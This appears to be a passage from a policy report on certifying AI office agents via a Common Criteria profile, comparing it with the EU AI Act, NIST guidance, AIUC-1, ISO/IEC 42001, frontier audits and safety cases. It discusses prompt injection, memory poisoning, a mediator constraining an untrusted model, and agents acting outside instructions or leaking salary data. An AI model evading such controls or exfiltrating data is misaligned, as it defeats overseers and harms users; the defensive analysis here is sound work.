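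Customers could then install every update immediately, but a certificate would mean much less than it does now, because an independent laboratory would no longer have tested the version they use. Suppose the vendor releases a build every week and the laboratory examines five a year at random. If a defect were present in only one build, the laboratory would have about a 10 percent chance of examining that build. The chance of examining at least one affected build would rise to about 67 percent if the defect stayed in ten consecutive builds, though the evaluators might still overlook it.

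A process can also work as designed and still let a bad model through, as Anthropic's pre-release audits did with Mythos 5. Process certification therefore suits the mediator better than the model, because the mediator's tests have definite answers.

Patel's other suggestion is to certify a small, stable core and accept that everything around it will change. A separately evaluated mediator is such a core. Customers lose less assurance this way, since a laboratory has still tested the part that enforces the limits, but the vendor has to resist adding features to that part. Patel considers neither suggestion ready for a scheme to use. A reasonable combination for agents would be a conventional certificate for the mediator and a certified process for everything else.

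### A command that reports the configuration

None of these procedures tells an administrator whether the agent in front of her still matches its certificate. The status command that Patel recommends would do so, and he considers it the most useful single improvement a vendor can make. Cryptographic modules have had indicators of their approved mode for years, and some vendors of certified products already supply tools that check the configuration. An agent profile could word the requirement as follows:

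> **FPT_CFG_EXT.1.1** The TSF shall report to administrators, on request and at every start, the versions of the runtime, mediator rules, standing instructions, tools and model, and every difference from the evaluated configuration.
>
> **FPT_CFG_EXT.1.2** The TSF shall produce this report without using the model.
>
> **FPT_CFG_EXT.1.3** The TSF shall notify an administrator when a new difference appears.

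A yes-or-no answer would be of little use, because it would soon be "no" for almost every agent. The report for the office agent might show that the runtime and the mediator rules match the certificate, that the model is newer than the last statistical test, and that someone gave the agent write access to the archive folder in March. The administrator could then withdraw the access and ask the vendor for the missing test results.

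The command takes little work to build, but the vendor has to update a signed list of approved versions after every test and every decision by the certification body. Evaluators can check the command by changing one setting at a time and comparing the reports. The command would not help against an intruder who had taken over the runtime, since the intruder could falsify the report.

For a hosted model, the runtime can report only the version name that the provider sends. To detect an unannounced change, the vendor could run the same 100 tasks every night and compare the results. If the agent began failing in 5 percent of runs, this check would almost certainly catch it on the first night (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994). But at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would miss the change on about nine nights out of ten.

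## How the profile fits other AI assurance proposals

Buyers can already ask for other kinds of assurance, although no vendor can yet have an office agent evaluated against a Common Criteria profile for agents. The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. NIST, the American standards agency, writes guidance on securing AI. AIUC-1 is a private standard for certifying AI agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its work with AI. Researchers have also proposed frontier audits, in which outsiders examine the companies that develop the most capable models, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given use.

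| Proposal | What it assesses | Who assesses | Evidence | How long it lasts | Legal effect | Sources of harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC agent profile | One version of a runtime | Accredited laboratory and certification body | Design documents, tests, attacks on the mediator | Up to five years under the EUCC | Can support a claim of compliance with part of Article 15 | All three, as far as the mediator's rules reach |
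| AI Act, Article 15 (cybersecurity) | A high-risk AI system | Usually its own provider | Technical documentation and tests | Until a substantial change | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | Outsiders |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | An organization's security measures | The organization itself | Its own choice | No expiry | None for private companies | Mainly outsiders |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and its vendor's controls | Private auditor | Policies, records, repeated tests | One year | None outside contracts | Outsiders and the model, users less directly |
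| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's management of AI | Certification body | Policies, records, interviews | Three years, with yearly checks | None outside contracts | Whichever risks the organization identifies |
| Frontier audit | A developer's models and practices | Independent auditor | Confidential documents, interviews, model access | Depends on the level | Mostly voluntary | Mainly the model and people who misuse it |
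| Safety case | A system in a stated use | Its developer, with reviewers | An argument that links tests, design and assumptions | While the assumptions hold | None unless a regulator demands one | Whichever the author includes |

These proposals mostly examine different things, so one rarely replaces another. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certified company can still sell an agent whose mediator has a serious flaw. Nor does a sound mediator show that the company acts on incident reports.

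### The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves a listed use, such as education, credit or employment decisions, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An office agent that looks up delivery dates is normally not high-risk, but it would probably become high-risk if the company used it to screen job applicants.

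The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the main dates. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. The requirements for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

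Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, such as the EUCC. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so it would be narrow for a certificate limited to logins and encryption and could be broader for one based on an agent profile.

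The shortcut in Article 42 is already law, but the Article 15 duty it would satisfy does not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15 but not Article 42.

The Omnibus added a second shortcut to Article 42, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. If a system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, and meets that law's conditions, the AI Act deems it to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Union repeated this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act in the AI Act to make it more visible. One condition is that the vendor's declaration of conformity shows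 the protection that Article 15 requires, so the vendor still needs evidence about AI-specific attacks.

A vendor that has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act anyway may see little reason to also pay for a Common Criteria certificate. The AI Act also lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. The certificate is then an expensive way to prove what the vendor may simply declare, and is mainly useful to customers who don't want to rely on that declaration.

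### Three threats under different articles

The presumption in Article 42 covers only cybersecurity, and of the agent profile's three threats, only T.INJECTION is clearly a cybersecurity threat. The Act deals with user mistakes mainly in Article 14, on human oversight, and in the robustness part of Article 15, which covers errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with a system. Model misbehavior falls mostly under the Act's rules on robustness and risk management.

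A vendor could therefore pay for all three modules of the profile and receive a presumption for only one. The other results, such as those from the tests of rollback and confirmation prompts, could still go into the technical documentation that the Act requires, but authorities would have to judge them like any other evidence.

In every evaluation of a rented model, the runtime vendor lacks information about the model, and the Omnibus may help with this. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Companies that publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A vendor could use such an agreement to obtain the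 test results for the model behavior report (ALC_MBE_EXT). If its agent is not high-risk, the vendor has no such right and must rely on its bargaining power.

Who supervises an agent also depends on who made its model. If one company develops both the general-purpose model and the agent, the EU's AI Office supervises the agent, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. If the Act requires an outside assessment of such an agent, the AI Office is responsible for it and assigns the work to notified bodies, the organizations designated to assess products under the Act. A Common Criteria laboratory would need a separate designation as a notified body to do this work.

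### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, is meant to give vendors that assess themselves criteria for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and by early December it was apparently still a draft. A vendor that follows it will gain a presumption of conformity only after the bodies adopt the final standard and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

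The draft prEN 18282 requires the vendor to follow a fixed sequence: list the system's assets, vulnerabilities and relevant threats, decide which risks matter, then select and test measures. A protection profile moves from a security problem to requirements in a similar way. The draft also has a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets, which CLR Labs uses in its own modular profile. A CC profile fixes these choices for a whole type of product, while prEN 18282 leaves them to each vendor. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets the vendor use an alternative and justify it in the documentation.

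The draft covers five kinds of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of model flaws. For each, it describes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. An agent profile that treats the model as untrusted would contribute mostly to control, which is CEN-CENELEC's term for limiting the consequences of an attack. If someone has poisoned the office agent's model, the mediator can stop the model from sending out the salary file, but it cannot prevent the poisoning or detect it in the training data. Evidence for prevention and detection measures has to come from the model's developer.

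The draft's definition of indirect prompt injection fits the supplier's hidden lines well, but its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during use. A note planted in the agent's memory might therefore count as either attack. A profile written for European buyers should include a table that matches its threats to the draft's terms.

The draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties, so it largely excludes user mistakes and unprompted misbehavior by the agent. Its definition of an incident is wider and covers events that compromise a system's integrity without an attacker. If an employee has the agent delete the wrong folder, that might count as an incident, but the draft's measures would do little to prevent it.

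Until the standard is ready, some authorities offer provisional advice. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a nonbinding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The guide lists ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27017 among the technical references vendors can use. Both concern how an organization manages security, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation covers a particular product.

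A Common Criteria profile for agents is unlikely to be ready when the Act's requirements start. A working group that begins in January 2027 could finish its draft in six months if it works fast. Certifying the profile might take another seven months, as it did for the Japanese identity-card profile, and the first product evaluation might take nine. On that schedule, the first certificate would appear in November 2028, eleven months after the requirements for hiring and similar uses take effect.

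### American guidance and the word "profile"

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15. Its federal work on agent security is mainly voluntary guidance, much of it recently renamed. An executive order of September 29, 2026, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI, the NIST center that divides threats differently from the profile, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

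NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* began in February 2026. NIST plans to write voluntary guidelines that feed into industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research, including work on ways for agents to prove their identity and on security evaluations that help consumers compare products. These evaluations come closest to product certification, but the initiative does not set up laboratories or issue certificates. The industry has not clearly asked for them either. In their summary of the responses to CAISI's request for information, Riggs and colleagues highlight calls for implementation guidance, information sharing and the promotion of standards.

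NIST's control overlays are more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security measures, called controls. An overlay is a complete set of these controls, adapted to a particular situation and supplemented with guidance, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. For the office agent, an overlay might add to the least-privilege control that the agent's account may reach only the files its current task needs.

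NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems with several agents. NIST had hoped to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By October 20, 2026, the project had released a concept paper and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, but no draft for agents. NIST says private companies will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. The overlays could matter more inside the government, because federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems.

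NIST's Cyber AI Profile is a "community profile", which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to the shared interests of a group of organizations. It is not a protection profile in the Common Criteria sense, though its name can suggest one. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI and defenses that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for the same year. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

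Outcome PR.AA-05 in the Cybersecurity Framework calls for an organization to manage access permissions and follow the principle of least privilege. The organization decides for itself what this means for the office agent and whether it has done enough. In the CC profile, FDP_ACF.1.2/TASK turns the same principle into a rule that an evaluator can test by requesting a forbidden call. A NIST profile has no target of evaluation, no prescribed tests and no certificate, so a vendor's claim that its agent is "certified to the Cyber AI Profile" would be meaningless.

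NIST's guidance can still supply material for a CC profile. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. Evaluators could use it as a checklist for T.INJECTION.

Regulation elsewhere in the American government is thin, but this could change. Joshi and colleagues point out that a footnote in April 2026 guidance from three banking regulators excludes generative and agentic AI, although the guidance holds each bank responsible for governing the systems it uses. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the government might permit leading AI companies to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could adopt a CC profile, write its own product standard or concentrate on the companies' conduct. Adopting a CC profile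 seems the least likely, because frontier model developers have little experience with Common Criteria.

### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

AIUC-1 is the closest private counterpart to an agent profile. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes the standard and also offers insurance against harm caused by agents. Independent auditors check a vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent. A certificate lasts a year, but the vendor has to repeat the technical tests every quarter, which is slightly less often than Anthropic's recent releases.

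The standard sets objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", and note that the standard deliberately leaves the runtime mechanism unspecified. One vendor might meet B006 with a mediator and another with a model that reviews each tool call, and an auditor could accept both.

The CC profile would accept only the mediator as a certified control. AIUC-1 is better suited to questions without a definite answer, such as how often the agent makes things up, because new test results can replace old ones without reopening the whole certificate. A vendor could reasonably want both and offer the CC evaluation of its mediator as evidence for AIUC-1's B006.

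ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to an organization rather than a product. The certification body checks whether the organization has policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. These checks address an important gap in product certification, because someone has to decide which tasks the office agent may perform and who investigates when it deletes a folder. Certificates typically run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

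But the standard lets each organization assess its own risks and choose its own controls. Two certified companies can run the same agent with very different permissions, and a reader can't tell from either certificate whether the agent can send the salary file to an outsider. Management-system certificates in general are evidence of an orderly process, so the quality of the resulting product has to be checked separately.

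### Audits of frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors closely examine how a developer trains its models and decides to release them. Neither a runtime evaluation nor a management-system audit does this in depth. The auditors would have deep and secure access to confidential information. They would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and examine its internal use of AI as well as its public products.

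The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which resemble CC's evaluation assurance levels (EALs) more in name than in content. An EAL applies to the evaluation of one product, while an AI Assurance Level describes how much confidence an audit of a company can justify, given the auditors' access, time and ability to detect deception. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

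An auditor with access to training records and staff could have asked Anthropic why it released Mythos 5 without the exercises on stopping at obstacles. A CC laboratory evaluating an office agent built on Mythos 5 would have had no reason to see those records unless the profile required the model behavior report.

The buyer could not rely on the audit alone, because the agent's runtime usually comes from another vendor, whose mediator might not work even if the company's practices are excellent. Auditors also need access that companies can refuse, and buyers have no established market in which to compare auditors. If the developer pays, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as a CC laboratory paid by a vendor.

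### What a safety case would ask of the office agent

A safety case starts from a safety claim and works back to the evidence needed to support it. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have used the method for decades. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapt it to advanced AI. They write that a developer can argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The developer can also defer to credible AI advisers that judge the system safe.

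The agent profile fits the control argument. For the office agent, one branch of a safety case might claim that no outsider will receive salary data they may not read. The argument could have four steps:

1. Every outgoing message passes through the mediator.
2. The mediator refuses a message if an outside recipient may not read all the data in it, unless the user approves.
3. The labels on the data are correct.
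4. Users refuse to approve harmful messages.

A CC evaluation could supply good evidence for the first two steps. It could also support the third if the evaluators checked every route data takes into the runtime and the file server reported readers correctly. The fourth step is weak because few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. A reviewer of the safety case would have to reject the claim as it stands or ask for a stronger rule, such as a ban on sending salary data outside the company at all.

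The rationale in a security target is also an argument, but evaluators take its assumptions as given, whereas reviewers of a safety case can challenge them. Safety cases are therefore better at finding the weak step in a whole system. However, the developer usually writes the safety case and can choose a flattering structure. Reviewers also have no common pass mark, so safety cases for similar agents are hard to compare.

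### Where Common Criteria adds something

The profile would mainly contribute precise claims that a second laboratory could retest. AIUC-1 and prEN 18282 leave more of the mechanism to the vendor than the profile would, and NIST's guidance leaves nearly all of it to the user.

Common Criteria also has accredited laboratories and government-backed schemes that review their work. A new system would need years to build both. Countries in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates, within the arrangement's limits, whereas a European declaration of conformity has no comparable standing in the United States.

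The standard adds little on how organizations should act. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices for incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions, aimed mainly at developers that train and test highly capable agents. The agent profile would help with about four of them: technical limits, monitoring, collecting evidence and shutting an agent down. It would do little for staff drills, coordination with affected parties, notifying the government or informing the public. The agencies also advise developers to investigate near misses, in which an incident was a foreseeable risk but did not happen. A product certificate gives a vendor no particular reason to look for these.

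Common Criteria also adds little assurance about the model's behavior. A CC evaluation could include the profile's statistical tests, but they would be no better than the same tests in an AIUC-1 audit, and the CC process is slower.

### The case for building on Common Criteria

The best argument for using CC is that it is good at producing evidence the other proposals need. B006 in AIUC-1, the control measures in prEN 18282, least privilege in NIST's guidance and the control argument in a safety case all depend on showing that a limit on the agent holds. One CC evaluation could provide that evidence for all of them. Without a shared evaluation, each auditor or regulator has to examine the mediator separately or trust the vendor.

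Buyers can accept this argument without believing that CC certificates are reliable in general. A published profile can rule out a narrow evaluation boundary or assumptions that favor the product, and a small mediator is easier to examine than a large product. Article 42 also gives a certificate some legal value in the EU under existing law, though the article covers only part of what the profile tests.

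### The case for a separate scheme

However, the profile already has to add five extended components, statistical tests and a special rule for model updates to Common Criteria. With so many additions, a laboratory would be using a largely new method that is still called Common Criteria.

That name could mislead buyers into thinking that the model is safe. A separate scheme could focus on the model's measured behavior, issue results that expire after a few months, and revise its attacks as soon as new ones appear. Common Criteria changes too slowly for this. The separate scheme could also examine the vendor's conduct in the same audit.

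The case for a separate scheme is stronger for the model and the company than for the mediator. A new scheme would have to test the mediator much as a CC laboratory does, but with less experience and no international recognition agreement. It is therefore sensible to use a narrow CC profile for the runtime and a faster scheme for everything that depends on the model.

This division works only if the faster scheme accepts the CC result. For instance, an AIUC-1 auditor could treat a valid certificate as sufficient evidence that the mediator enforces its rules, and spend the time testing whether those rules suit the customer's work. If auditors retested the mediator, the vendor would pay twice for the same evidence and probably drop the certificate that its customers asked for less often.
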